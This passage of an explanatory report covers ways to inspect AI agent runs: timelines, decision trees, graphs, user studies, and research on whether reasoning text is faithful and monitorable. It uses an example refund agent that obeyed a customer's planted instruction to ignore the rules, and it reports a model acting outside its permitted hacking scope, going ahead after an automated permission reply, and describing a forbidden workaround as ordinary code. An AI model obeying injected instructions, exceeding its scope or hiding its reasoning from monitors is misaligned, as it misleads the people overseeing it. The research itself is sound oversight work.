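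Kawamoto and colleagues ran Pi ten times on each of two real bugs. The first bug affected how Immich, a photo program, orders albums. Four of the runs took a similar approach to fixing it, and the researchers compared two of them. In one, the agent repeatedly edited the code and then ran tests. In the other, it edited the code several times and ran no tests afterward. In the run with tests, several turns passed between the first edit and the first test, but later tests came immediately after edits. This suggests that the agent first had to work out how to run a suitable test, so having it identify one early might help.

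The second bug was an unnecessary scroll bar in Metabase, a data-analysis program. They compared two attempts to fix it that both used many tokens. In one, the model reasoned at length and kept reconsidering how to fix the bug. In the other, it read large files. An engineer might tell the first agent to pick a plan and move on, and the second to read only the relevant part of a file.

Both cases are demonstrations that involve one agent and a few selected runs. Kawamoto and colleagues did not assess whether those runs solved the task, and they have not yet checked the accuracy of the color labels or tested the tool with users.

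The filtered rows would also suit agents that don't write code. For the refund run, they might look like this:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Message | Order | | | |
| Changes something | | | Note | Refund | |
| Writes to the customer | | | | | Confirmation |
| Asks a person | | | | | |

The empty last row is the most useful because it shows that the agent never asked anyone, which is easy to miss in a list of ten spans.

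Commercial trace viewers are better suited to finding which steps took the most time. In HoneyHive's *Timeline view*, each span is a horizontal bar with a width proportional to its duration, and nested spans are indented under their parents. OpenSearch's *Agent Graph & Path* describes a similar chart next to a graph of the agent's steps and a tree with each span's token count and latency. Selecting a row in the tree highlights the same span in the other two views.

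Langfuse also has a tree, a timeline and a graph. Its timeline fits a trace of twelve or twelve hundred spans on one screen and zooms like a map, as Kabardin (2026) explains in *Responsive Timeline*. Colors mark the type of span, and names appear when there is room. Kabardin (2026) describes the graph's two modes in *Graph View*. One collapses all steps with the same name into a single node with a counter and draws loops as cycles, while the other gives every call its own node. According to Langfuse's *Agent Graphs*, the software can infer the graph from the timing and nesting of the spans. An arrow in such a graph means that one step followed another, not necessarily that the first caused the second.

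Some tasks need a timeline that includes events outside the agent. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in a simulated smartphone where messages can arrive while the agent is still thinking. Its interface shows a graph of the scheduled events and their dependencies above the agent's timestamped thoughts, actions and tool responses. A developer can go back to one of the agent's steps, edit it and replay the run from there. In one task, the agent asks colleagues who will order a cab and has to order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. Because the simulated clock keeps running while the model generates text, an agent can choose the right action but take it too late, which a timeline without durations would not show. Froger and colleagues report that the interface made writing test tasks about five times faster, but this is a different job from diagnosing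 a failure.

*AgentSeer* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows which agents, tools and memory stores took part in an action. It places a chronological graph of actions beside a map of the system's components, and clicking an action highlights the components it involved. Fixed rules build both graphs from recorded spans, so the same trace always produces the same graphs. Wicaksono and colleagues demonstrate the tool on six agents that analyze a shop's sales, but they don't measure whether it helps anyone.

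### Measured effects on readers

Three of these tools have been tested in controlled studies: VibeTrace, AgentStepper and AgentGUI. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents the last of these, an interface for watching and redirecting agents.

| Tool and task | People | Compared with | Time per question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentGUI, questions about a run | 8 | Another trace viewer | 90 s against 145 s | 93% against 80% |
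| VibeTrace, questions about a run | 20 | The agent's terminal output | 44 s against 100 s | 95% against 76% |
| AgentStepper, questions about a run | 12 | Raw logs | Fixed time limit | 67% against 64% |
| AgentStepper, finding a bug | 11 | Raw logs | Fixed time limit | 60% against 17% |

AgentGUI has a feed of events and an overview on a clock-time axis, among other views. Each participant took a quiz on one run using AgentGUI and on another using the agent's own viewer. AgentGUI's gains were clearest for questions about where the time went and which files the agent had produced. For other types of question, the difference in speed could be due to chance, and a single score of 50 percent with the agent's own viewer accounts for part of the difference in accuracy. Both viewers contained the same categories of information, so the gain in speed probably came from the layout. But participants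 could tell from the questions where to look, so the quiz tested how quickly people can find a fact more than whether they can find a cause.

VibeTrace's study came closer to testing diagnosis, since participants had to identify the root cause of an error in some questions. But the questions were multiple-choice, and each covered only an excerpt from a run. Finding the cause of a failure in a complete run, without a list of answers, is considerably harder.

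AgentStepper presents a run as two parallel conversations, one between the agent's program and the model and one between the program and its tools. It also shows how the code changed after each step. It barely improved people's understanding of a run, but people using it found bugs in the agent's program in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 12 for people using raw logs. In one of the two bugs, a tool reported success for an edit that never reached the code. AgentStepper let people see that no code had changed, which was very hard to discover from the logs. The groups were small, but the result fits what Chen and colleagues found about fuller records. A better layout makes a run faster to read, but it can't supply information about the environment that was never recorded.

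*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for labeling and displaying the runs of program-repair agents. The only evaluation is a survey of five researchers, who mostly found the tool more efficient than raw logs. Nobody checked whether their diagnoses were correct.

### Reading a timeline

The easiest approach is to start from the damage and work backwards to the step after which the agent was unlikely to prevent it. The reader then keeps going back, comparing each step with the task, to find the first one that departs from it. In the refund run, both are step 3, but in a long run the first departure can come dozens of steps before the other.

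Someone who looks only at the error marks on a timeline can miss the cause of a failure. One of Yan and colleagues' participants had asked an agent to compare two interface techniques and present the result as a web page. The agent never produced the page, and the timeline showed three errors in red. The first came from a search service that had received too many requests, but it did no harm because later searches worked. The second was a shell command that was too long for the system, and the third was a call to a file-writing tool that the agent didn't have. Both happened because nobody had given the agent that tool. Without it, the agent first tried to save its notes by putting all the text into one command. The tool was already missing before the first step, so the timeline had no event showing the omission. The participant learned of it from the summary at the end of the run, and could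 have confirmed it from the list of tools.

Comparing a run with a successful run of the same task makes it easier to find where it went wrong. Shu and colleagues' software aligns two runs by the type and target of each action, such as reading a particular file, and marks the stretches that don't match. Not every mismatch is a fault, since two agents can reach the same result by different routes. In their opening example, two agents repaired the same bug, one in 10 steps and the other in 49 steps that included repeated failures.

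Comparing runs only by file names may not show any difference between a good run and a bad one. Across 2,500 runs, Shu and colleagues found that the choice of files was too coarse to separate success from failure, while the choice of functions within the files and the way the agent finished its work were more informative. Even a finer comparison only suggests where to look, because the same agent can take a different path by chance. They expressly do not offer their method as a way to determine the root cause of a single run.

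### How a timeline misleads

People tend to take whatever comes just before a failure as its cause. In TraceView, users make that judgment explicit by labeling how steps are related. The labels for a test result and the agent's next thought, for instance, include "informative", "misinterpretation" and "no influence". Labeling takes a lot of work. Sajadi and colleagues mention an earlier study in which two researchers labeled 14,000 such pairs in 120 runs, and the first round alone took months. The labels also depend on what the agent wrote. The agent may not mention a test result that influenced its next thought, or may mention one that made no difference. Someone has to change the result and re-run the agent to find out whether it mattered.

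Summaries can omit the detail that explains a run. AgentStepper uses a language model to condense each message into one sentence. For the customer's message in the refund run, a reasonable sentence would be "The customer asks for a full refund". That is accurate, but it leaves out the instruction to ignore the rules, which explains the run. Longer summaries help only up to a point, because some of TraceView's users found short previews lacking in context and long ones hard to scan. The developers Yan and colleagues interviewed also doubted agents' summaries of their own work and preferred to see observable actions. A summary is good enough for deciding what to read next, but a finding about the cause should quote the original message.

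Choices that leave no event are the hardest to see on a timeline. If an agent skips an identity check, for example, there is no span for it. Readers will notice the gap only if they know the check should be there, either from the shop's rules or from a run in which the agent did it. Even then, they may not know why it is missing. At step 3, the agent may have considered asking a person and rejected the idea, or never considered it.

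## Showing an agent's choices as a tree or graph

A timeline shows the one path the agent took. A decision tree also shows the alternatives, with a fork at each decision point. People use the term "decision tree" for at least four kinds of drawing that look alike but are based on different evidence.

| Tree | Where its branches come from | What a branch means | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
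| Recorded options | Notes in which the agent listed options | The agent wrote this option down | What the agent wrote, and at which step |
| Sampled continuations | Many restarts of the agent from one point | The agent did this in some of the restarts | Which options were live, and roughly how often the agent takes each |
| Look-ahead | The search a planning agent ran before it acted | The agent calculated a value for this option | Why the calculation favored one option |
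| Fitted policy | A statistical fit to many past decisions | In cases like these, the agent usually did this | The agent's habits, as far as the fit is good |

### Options the agent wrote down

In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a tree of recorded options for agents that carry out research. They first interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers whose agents ran for under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. All 12 had trouble working out what an agent had decided and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had set an experiment's sample size to 20 instead of 2,000. Another had an entire experiment ruined by a single wrong if-statement, and noticed only because the result looked suspicious to someone who knew the field.

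Atlas puts the research goal at the root of the tree. Each node below it is one turn of the agent, and the branches are directions the agent pursued, deferred or ruled out. A ruled-out branch shows the agent's reason for closing it. Clicking a node opens a card that describes what the agent did, how the step was meant to serve the goal, and which papers, hypotheses or experiments it used or produced. A linked view arranges those outputs as a list, table, timeline, cluster map, scatter plot or graph.

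If the refund agent had kept similar notes, its tree might look like this:

```
Goal: answer the customer's message
└─ Step 1: open the message
   └─ Step 2: look up the order
      └─ Step 3: decide what to do
         ├─ PURSUED    refund in full
         │             └─ Step 4: pay
         │                └─ Step 5: write to the customer
         ├─ DEFERRED   ask for proof of a fault
         │             ("can follow up later")
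         └─ RULED OUT  refuse
                       ("the message authorizes an exception")
```

An investigator who read the reason on the last branch would go straight to the customer's message. The next section discusses whether a recorded reason is the real one.

To test Atlas, Suh and colleagues recruited 14 researchers, each of whom submitted two research goals. The agent carried out one run for each goal, 28 in all. On average, a run lasted 84 minutes and contained 15.9 turns, 22.2 deferred options and 6.2 ruled-out options. Each participant then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in a baseline workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer, spending about 20 minutes on each. The team varied which tool participants used first so that the order would not bias the comparison.

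| Median rating | Atlas | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Decision transparency (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Making sense of the outputs (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 8.8 | 12.0 |

The baseline log contained the same kinds of pursued, deferred and ruled-out paths as Atlas, so Atlas's advantage did not come from having more information. Participants using the baseline often overlooked the alternatives because they had to pick them out of a long narration. With the tree, eight participants treated the paths not taken as a list of things to try next. All 14 preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why, although three found it easier to keep their place in the baseline.

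These results are self-reports, and the study did not measure whether people found more errors. One of the six review tasks asked participants to find a decision they would have made differently and explain whether the agent's reasoning was sound, but the results consist of ratings, which Suh and colleagues acknowledge do not show that verification improved. The closest evidence on errors comes from a follow-up in which six participants used Atlas for about a week. One had understood from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but learned from the tree that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

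The two tools also showed different runs. The runs reviewed in Atlas contained 151 outputs on average, compared with 190 in the baseline, mainly because they had fewer papers. The gap varied so much between participants that it may well be due to chance, but having less to read could explain part of the lower workload.

A tree with many branches may also reflect an instruction to list alternatives more than any hesitation by the agent. Atlas's agent works in cycles of five phases, and in two of them it is instructed to list two or three deferred options. If the 15.9 turns were spread evenly over the phases, those instructions alone would produce between 13 and 19 of the 22.2 deferred options.

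### Options the agent takes when restarted

The alternative to reading the agent's notes is to put the agent back at the decision point many times and see what it does. Let h be the history just before step 3, containing the instructions, the customer's message and the order record. If the investigator restarts the agent n times from h with the original model and settings, the estimated probability of an action a is

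π̂(a | h) = (number of restarts in which the agent chose a) / n

The first section supposed that the agent handles messages like this one correctly 75 percent of the time. With invented numbers to match, 100 restarts might give this tree:

```
Just before step 3: 100 restarts
├─ 68  refuse
├─ 25  refund in full
├─  7  pass the case to a person
└─  0  ask for proof of a fault
```

The agent's behavior differs from the recorded tree on every alternative. The agent's notes listed refusal as ruled out, but the agent refused more often than it did anything else. They listed asking for proof as an open option, but the agent never chose it. The notes didn't mention passing the case to a person, which the agent did seven times.

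Both drawings can be accurate. The notes are what the agent wrote in one run, while the counts describe what it tends to do from that point. The counts are better evidence that refusal was a real possibility. The notes still help explain why this run continued to a payment, because they became part of the prompt for step 4.

The restart has to come before the reasoning text of step 3, because the sentence "the message authorizes an exception" would make a refund more likely in the continuations, just as the note does before step 4.

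A count of zero does not prove that an option was impossible. If the agent takes an option with probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n restarts is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 3 percent and n = 100, that is about 5 percent, so the investigator can be fairly confident that the agent asks for proof less than 3 percent of the time. An option with a 1 percent chance would not appear in more than a third of such experiments, though it still matters in a shop that receives thousands of messages.

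Someone also has to decide which continuations count as the same branch. Tool calls are easy to group by name and arguments, but refusals are worded differently each time. A flat refusal and a refusal that promises store credit could reasonably go on one branch or two, and the choice changes the percentages.

The first level of a sampled tree is the easiest to produce. The investigator can use the stored prompt to sample the agent's next action and stop before any tool runs. Deeper levels depend on tool results, so the investigator has to rebuild the environment. They also add many more branches. If the agent has three options it might choose at each of five steps, the tree has 243 paths, and sampling 100 times at every fork takes 12,100 model calls. It therefore makes sense to sample only at a few suspicious steps. Further work is needed to estimate how much each option would have changed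 the outcome, which a later section covers.

### Options a planning agent calculated

Some agents build a tree before they act, as chess programs do. Researchers at Oregon State University used a tree-building agent that plays Tug of War, a game they made with the engine of the strategy game StarCraft II. Two players each defend two bases. Every 30 seconds, for up to 40 rounds, they buy buildings that produce soldiers, who then fight without further orders.

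Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, describe how the agent chooses. It has three learned components: a ranker that picks out promising actions, a transition model that predicts the next state of the game, and an evaluator that estimates the chance of winning from a state. Write T(s, a, b) for the state that the transition model predicts if the agent plays a and the opponent plays b, and v(s) for the evaluator's estimate. The value of an action is then

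Q(s, a) = min over b of W(T(s, a, b))

W(s′) = max over a′ of min over b′ of v(T(s′, a′, b′))

The agent looks two rounds ahead, assuming that the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the agent and that the agent will make its own best move in the second round. It plays the action with the highest Q. To keep the calculation manageable, the agent considers 20 of its own actions and 10 replies in the first round, then 5 and 3 in the second. This still produces 20 × 10 × 5 × 3 = 3,000 final states for one purchase.

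Here the tree is the decision procedure itself. If the agent bought marines, it did so because that action had the highest value, and anyone can trace that value back through the predicted states, though the predictions and values can still be wrong. Three developers and two designers of the system spent about four hours together examining trees from 13 games the agent had lost. They focused on decisions just before a sudden drop in the estimated chance of winning, and on those where the estimates differed sharply between actions. In one tree the agent predicted that a damaged base would regain health, which the rules don't allow. In another it predicted soldiers of a type that the opponent had no building to produce.

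The five experts had built the agent, so they knew what to look for. In *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021) gave the trees to people who knew strategy games but had not studied AI. The researchers adapted the Army's after-action review into a series of questions. Before a decision, the reviewer predicts what should happen. After watching it, the reviewer describes what happened, uses the tree to explain why, and says what the agent should change.

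Eleven people tried this with paper trees, and 22 others with an interactive version. In the interactive study, some participants saw the whole two-round tree, and the rest saw only the first row of actions with a value for each. Those with the whole tree made 48 statements that drew on the explanation, and the others made 20. They could also check the agent's predictions against the game and point out a wrong one. The four faults that the other group reported were all disagreements with the agent's strategy, such as its failure to spend its money. The samples were small and the studies mainly qualitative, but the difference makes sense because the second group couldn't see the predicted states and so couldn't check them.

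People also infer more from the tree than it shows. Several participants in the paper study were sure that the agent was following a long-term plan, although it looked only two rounds ahead.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested the after-action review questions in a larger and stricter experiment. In it, 65 players searched for 10 known bugs in the agent's trees. The bugs were errors the agent really made, some of them exaggerated to make them noticeable. About half the players worked through the questions, and the others searched as they liked.

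| Average per player | With review questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the 10 bugs found | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that were real bugs | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Both groups had the same trees, so this is evidence for asking structured questions, not for using trees instead of logs. The players with the questions also had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and could label what they found, so it is unclear which part of the process helped. Even with all these aids, they missed more than three quarters of the bugs, and most of their reports were false alarms.

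An agent that runs the plain loop from the first section doesn't calculate a look-ahead tree. If the refund agent writes "if I refuse, the customer will complain", that sentence is a recorded option, and a diagram shouldn't show it as a calculated one. A look-ahead tree exists only if the harness generates several candidate actions, scores their predicted consequences and picks one by score. A team that builds such a harness should log the rejected candidates and their scores, because the transcript of executed steps won't contain them.

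### A small tree fitted to many past decisions

A fitted tree summarizes how an agent usually behaves. The investigator collects many past decisions, describes each by a few features, and has an algorithm search for yes-or-no questions that separate the cases by what the agent did. One common measure of how mixed a group of cases is, called Gini impurity, is

G = 1 − Σ pₐ²

where pₐ is the share of cases in which the agent took action a. A group in which the agent always did the same thing has G = 0.

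Suppose the shop has 100 past refund requests, of which the agent paid 60 and refused 40, so that G = 0.48. Asking whether the order qualifies for a refund brings the average impurity down to about 0.10. Asking next whether the message tells the agent to ignore the rules brings it to 0.09. The tree then has three endpoints, called leaves:

| Order qualifies? | Message says to ignore the rules? | Cases | Refunded | The tree's prediction |
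|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | 54 | 54 | Refund |
| No | No | 22 | 0 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | 24 | 6 | Refuse |

The usual test of a fitted tree is its fidelity, the share of decisions in which its prediction matches what the agent did. This tree matches 94 of 100 decisions, but the six it gets wrong are the refunds that should not have gone out. An investigator who looked only at the predictions would conclude that the agent refuses all such requests, so the counts in each leaf are more informative than the overall percentage. Investigators should also measure fidelity on cases that the algorithm didn't use to build the tree, since a large enough tree can memorize its own examples.

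In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2021) fitted decision trees to agents that control simulated vehicles. Their algorithm chooses questions that separate cases by the agent's action, its expected reward, and how its situation is changing, and the user sets the weight of each. For a car on a straight road, described by position and speed, they used 10,000 observations and trees of up to 200 leaves. For a lunar lander described by eight numbers, they used 100,000 observations, grew the tree to up to 1,000 leaves, and chose the 450-leaf version based on its performance on separate validation data.

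They report fidelity as curves of prediction error against the number of leaves, not as a single percentage of matching decisions. On the lander, the errors did not fall close to zero, but the tree still revealed a habit that would be hard to notice in any single run. Although the task is symmetrical, the agent approached the landing zone in a wider curve from the right than from the left, and sometimes missed it.

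Readers can easily infer more from such a tree than it supports. Bewley and Lawry can generate sentences from it, for example that the car would have slowed down if its speed had been at least 0.045. This counterfactual claim comes from the fitted tree, so someone would have to put the agent in that situation to confirm it.

The method also needs features that people can understand. Position and speed already are such features, but the refund agent's situation is several pages of text. In the example, "message says to ignore the rules" became a question in the tree only because somebody thought of it and labeled 100 messages. Without that label, the algorithm would have put all 46 orders that didn't qualify into one leaf, and the six wrongful refunds would have looked like random errors.

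### Graphs that merge or link steps

Unlike a tree, a graph lets paths rejoin and loop, which suits agents that keep returning to the same file or test. *Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) shows each distinct command of a coding agent as one node, merging repeated uses. Color marks whether the agent was locating the bug, patching the code or validating the patch. Fixed rules assign these phases using context, so running a test can count as locating the bug before an edit and as validation afterward. Clicking a merged node opens a tab for every step at which the agent used that command.

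Across 3,973 runs, the average log had 35,664 lines and the average graph had 34.5 nodes. Merging shrank the graphs by about 15 percent on average. Most of the reduction comes from the fact that a node takes up the same space however much text it represents. The line counts also depend heavily on the log format. Runs of Claude Sonnet 4 in the coding harness SWE-agent averaged 144,587 lines, while runs of Claude 4 in another harness, OpenHands, averaged 2,004 lines even though their graphs were larger.

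Jyu and colleagues had five people complete search tasks with this viewer and with SWE-agent's command-line viewer. They gave 2 correct answers out of 25 with the command-line viewer and 21 out of 25 with this one. Everyone used the command-line viewer first, so practice may have helped. The tasks, such as finding a run in which the agent repeated a command at least 20 times, were also well suited to a graph. The result supports using such a graph to spot loops in a large collection of runs, but none of the tasks involved working out why a run had failed.

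A fork in a merged graph may not be a decision point. If arrows lead from "run the tests" to both "edit the file" and "submit", the agent did one of these after an early test run and the other after a later one. It may never have faced a choice between them. To find out, a reader has to open the node and compare the test results at the two steps.

Other graphs try to show what influenced what. *AgentGraph*, by Wu, Cho and colleagues, uses a language model to extract agents, tasks, tools, inputs, outputs and people from the trace, and relations between them such as "consumed by" and "produces". In the refund run, this could link the customer's message to the agent that acted on it, a link missing from the parent column of an ordinary trace. The model processes long traces in overlapping pieces, and the software then merges the partial graphs and removes duplicates.

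TraceView, the labeling tool from the previous section, leaves that judgment to a person. It can draw each step as one node or split it into a thought, an action and a result. Sajadi and colleagues group the labeled links into families, so a user can display only the repetitions, or only the places where the agent contradicted or misread something. Their five survey participants gave ratings from 1 to 5, with a median of 4, when asked whether they could interpret the graph without guessing. Some wanted short summaries on the nodes instead of codes such as T0 and A0.

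### Missing, invented and unreadable branches

The most serious gap in a tree of recorded options is any choice that the agent didn't record as a choice. The sample of 20 and the wrong if-statement from the Atlas interviews are examples. An agent that types "20" into a program lists no alternatives, so the tree has no fork where the experiment went wrong. Asking the agent to record more options helps only with choices that it recognizes as choices. To find the others, an investigator has to compare the code and settings with the task, or restart the agent just before it set a value like the 20 and see whether the value varies.

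When a language model draws the tree or graph, it may also invent nodes or links. Wu and colleagues reduce this risk by attaching to each one the trace lines meant to justify it, which a user can open with one click. Another check rejects links of a type that the scheme doesn't allow, such as a tool delegating a task to a person. A link can still be false after passing both tests. For example, a reader who opens the cited lines will find both the customer's message and the refund, whether or not the message caused the refund. Wu and colleagues give no figures for how often the extracted links are right. It is therefore safer to check a sample of the links by hand, and to use fixed rules for whatever the log records directly, such as which tool ran.

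The remaining difficulty is size. No one can read 3,000 predicted states, so a usable look-ahead tree can show only some of them. Khanna and colleagues showed players five of the 20 actions: the two best, the middle one and the two worst. Some of Dodge and colleagues' participants wondered why the agent hadn't spent all its money, and the few actions shown could not answer that. Letting people expand the tree themselves only partly solves the problem. Of the 21 participants whose screens the researchers could analyze, 10 only panned and zoomed, so they saw nothing beyond what the tree showed at the start.

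*Why did my AI agent lose?*, by Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, therefore starts from a timeline of the whole game. The user picks a suspicious decision there and watches it in a replay before opening the tree, which collapses most actions to one line with the estimated chance of winning. In the paper's worked scenario, a user sees these estimates start to swing wildly at decision 13. The two purchases at the top of that decision's tree differ by only one marine, the weakest unit in the game, but the agent gave one a 98.7 percent chance of winning and the other 0.5 percent. The user concludes that the transition model is probably oversensitive to marines. The scenario is an illustration, not a user study, so it doesn't show how many people would find the same fault unaided.

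Collapsing branches can hide options that matter. Atlas groups neighboring ruled-out options into a single tile until the user zooms in. In the refund tree, that tile would hide the option to refuse and the reason given for rejecting it. A drawing should at least state how many options it hides and the rule for choosing which ones to show.

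## Whether an agent's stated reasons explain its choices

In the refund tree, the agent ruled out refusing the refund and gave the reason "the message authorizes an exception". Timelines and trees attach reasons like this to many steps, and readers can easily assume they explain the agent's choices. A stated reason can come from any of four sources, and what it proves depends on the source.

Reasoning text that the model writes before an action could have affected that action. It shows which facts and options the model mentioned, and in what order. Reasons that an agent records during a run, like those in the Atlas tree, belong in this category only if the agent wrote them before it acted.

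A provider may hide that text and show a summary, as Codex does. The summary is fair evidence of the main topics of the reasoning, but if it omits something, that is poor evidence that the reasoning did too, because outsiders can't compare the two texts. Professional testers can also lack access to the reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety lab Apollo Research compared Astra with GPT-5.5 because it had no access to the reasoning of the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

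Investigators can also question the agent afterwards. The agent answers from the transcript in its prompt, so its answer shows how it explains the record. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes asking models follow-up questions, such as "Did you do something sketchy?", while their original reasoning was still in the prompt. The questions helped a monitor, a second model that reads the record for misbehavior, but they helped less when the monitor could read only the answers and not the new reasoning behind them. Anyone who questions an agent should therefore keep both the answers and that reasoning.

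Finally, another model may have written the label after reading the transcript. The label is then evidence of how the transcript reads, and the labeling model can misread it. In OpenAI's tests of Astra, a monitor treated reasoning as suspicious when it described shortcuts the agent had tried and then reverted. Models have also made the opposite mistake, excusing other agents' conduct, as in the investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

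### Planting a cue

A stated reason is faithful if it influenced the agent's choice. Monitorability is how well a reader can predict something about the agent's behavior from its reasoning text. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain from the model's internal computation to its reasoning text to the monitor. For an agent, the chain also includes its actions, and each link can fail separately.

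Researchers can't directly observe what influenced a model's choice, so they add something they know can influence it. They ask the model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favors answer A. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic ran this test in 2025 on two models that reason before answering. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. When the hint was an answer the model had supposedly obtained through unauthorized access, Claude mentioned it 41 percent of the time and R1 19 percent. Reasoning texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't omitting it to save space.

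In another experiment, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do so in over 99 percent of cases, but in most of the test settings they mentioned using the hint less than 2 percent of the time. Often they instead wrote a justification for the wrong answer, which an investigator could find plausible even though it didn't explain the choice.

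Other tests give very different rates. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint influenced one of 12 open-weight models. An acknowledgment of the hint appeared only in the model's reasoning in 55.4 percent of cases, only in its visible answer in 0.5 percent, and in neither in 11.8 percent, leaving about 32 percent with an acknowledgment in both. The reasoning therefore acknowledged the hint in roughly 88 percent of cases. Rates also vary with the kind of hint. In an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, described in *Lie to Me* (2026), DeepSeek R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 percent of the time and helpful ones less than 2 percent.

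None of these percentages is therefore a reliable estimate for the refund agent. The comparison between reasoning and visible answer is more useful. If the shop stored only the agent's messages to customers, it may well have lost the only record of the agent mentioning the planted instruction.

### When the text is informative

Anthropic's questions were easy enough that the models didn't need to reason in writing, and Anthropic suggests that the real reasoning might be harder to leave out on more difficult tasks. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes a similar argument. It treats reasoning text as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, so the text can be informative without describing every step of the model's thinking.

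In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the records of a stronger model working on programming tasks. GPT-4o was looking for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Reading the model's reasoning could be far more effective than reading only its actions and outputs. Guan, Wang and colleagues ran a broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, with 13 evaluations in 24 environments by the count in OpenAI's 2025 article. In almost all of them, reasoning text was again substantially more informative to the monitor than actions, and longer reasoning was generally more informative than shorter reasoning.

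Reasoning text can also settle whether an agent misunderstood its situation. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult simulated hacking challenges, in which it often attacked targets outside the permitted scope. Before some actions, Astra asked the user for permission, received only an automated message and went ahead. In some of these cases, Astra had identified the message as automated in its reasoning. Without that text, an investigator could not have ruled out that Astra mistook the message for consent.

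An agent's written reasoning may be becoming weaker evidence of why it acted. Using Guan and colleagues' tests, OpenAI found Astra's reasoning less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most reasoning lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote shorter reasoning and more often wrote almost none. In some programming tasks, Astra also described a forbidden workaround as ordinary code modularization, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called it bypassing the constraint. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave a seemingly independent rationale. However, Astra's final answers to those questions cited the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so both the reasoning and the final answer are worth reading.

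OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks than earlier models without any reasoning text. A step that needed a page of written reasoning in 2025 may need none now, so investigators can't assume that older results hold for the model they are investigating.

### Why silence proves little

Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model may invent a justification for an answer it has already reached, but that its reasoning can be monitored when it has to write that reasoning out to reach the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this need to write the reasoning out is enough to make it monitorable.

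They first needed to know how often a factor had really mattered. Let p₁ be the share of attempts that give a particular answer when the factor is in the prompt, and p₀ the share when it isn't. Then

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of those answers that the factor must have influenced. This assumes that other causes produce the answer no more often with the factor present than without it. In the sampled tree, the refund agent paid in 25 of 100 restarts. Suppose it pays in 5 of 100 when someone deletes the planted instruction. R is then 0.8, so the instruction influenced at least 20 of the 25 payments. If the reasoning named it in only 10, then at least 10 influenced payments came with no mention of it.

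Bürger and colleagues applied this to a medical task in which Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions. They kept only cases in which the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the right diagnosis without reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers, and a record entry about the hormone thyroxine influenced at least 24 percent. The reasoning almost never presented either as a factor. A model labeled whether it did, and those labels agreed with human labels in 93 to 95 percent of cases across three datasets.

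Most of the influence of sex and the thyroxine entry must have passed through the model's written reasoning, even though the reasoning didn't mention either one. To test whether the model had instead adjusted its diagnosis at the last moment, the researchers took reasoning written without the attribute and inserted the attribute only at the point where the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7 percent of the full effect for sex and 14 percent for the thyroxine entry.

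The models had at most 31 billion parameters and the tasks were harmless, so the rates may not apply to large agents. Bürger and colleagues expect text to reveal a factor reliably when the model has to work on that factor for many consecutive steps, though they did not test this. Planning how to break into a server would probably take that many steps. Obeying a sentence in a customer's message takes hardly any reasoning, so if the refund agent's reasoning never mentioned the sentence, that would be weak evidence that the sentence didn't matter.

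Evidence from models' internal activity supports the same conclusion. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites work by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes, which are small classifiers applied to this activity. Probes applied before the model had written any reasoning were as good as a monitor that read the whole text at predicting whether the model would use a hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to calling these omissions "unfaithful", arguing that a model's computation may not fit into a step-by-step narrative, so leaving out a hint doesn't necessarily make the rest of the text false. That is a fair point about the word, but an investigator still can't find the omitted factor by reading the text.

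### Testing one sentence at a time

Cue tests show whether something in the prompt mattered. To find out whether a sentence in the reasoning mattered, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut the text just before that sentence and let the model continue 100 times. They discard continuations that begin with a sentence of similar meaning. They then compare the final answers in the rest with those from 100 continuations that keep the original sentence:

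importance(Sᵢ) = D(p′ ‖ p) = Σ p′(a) ln [p′(a) / p(a)]

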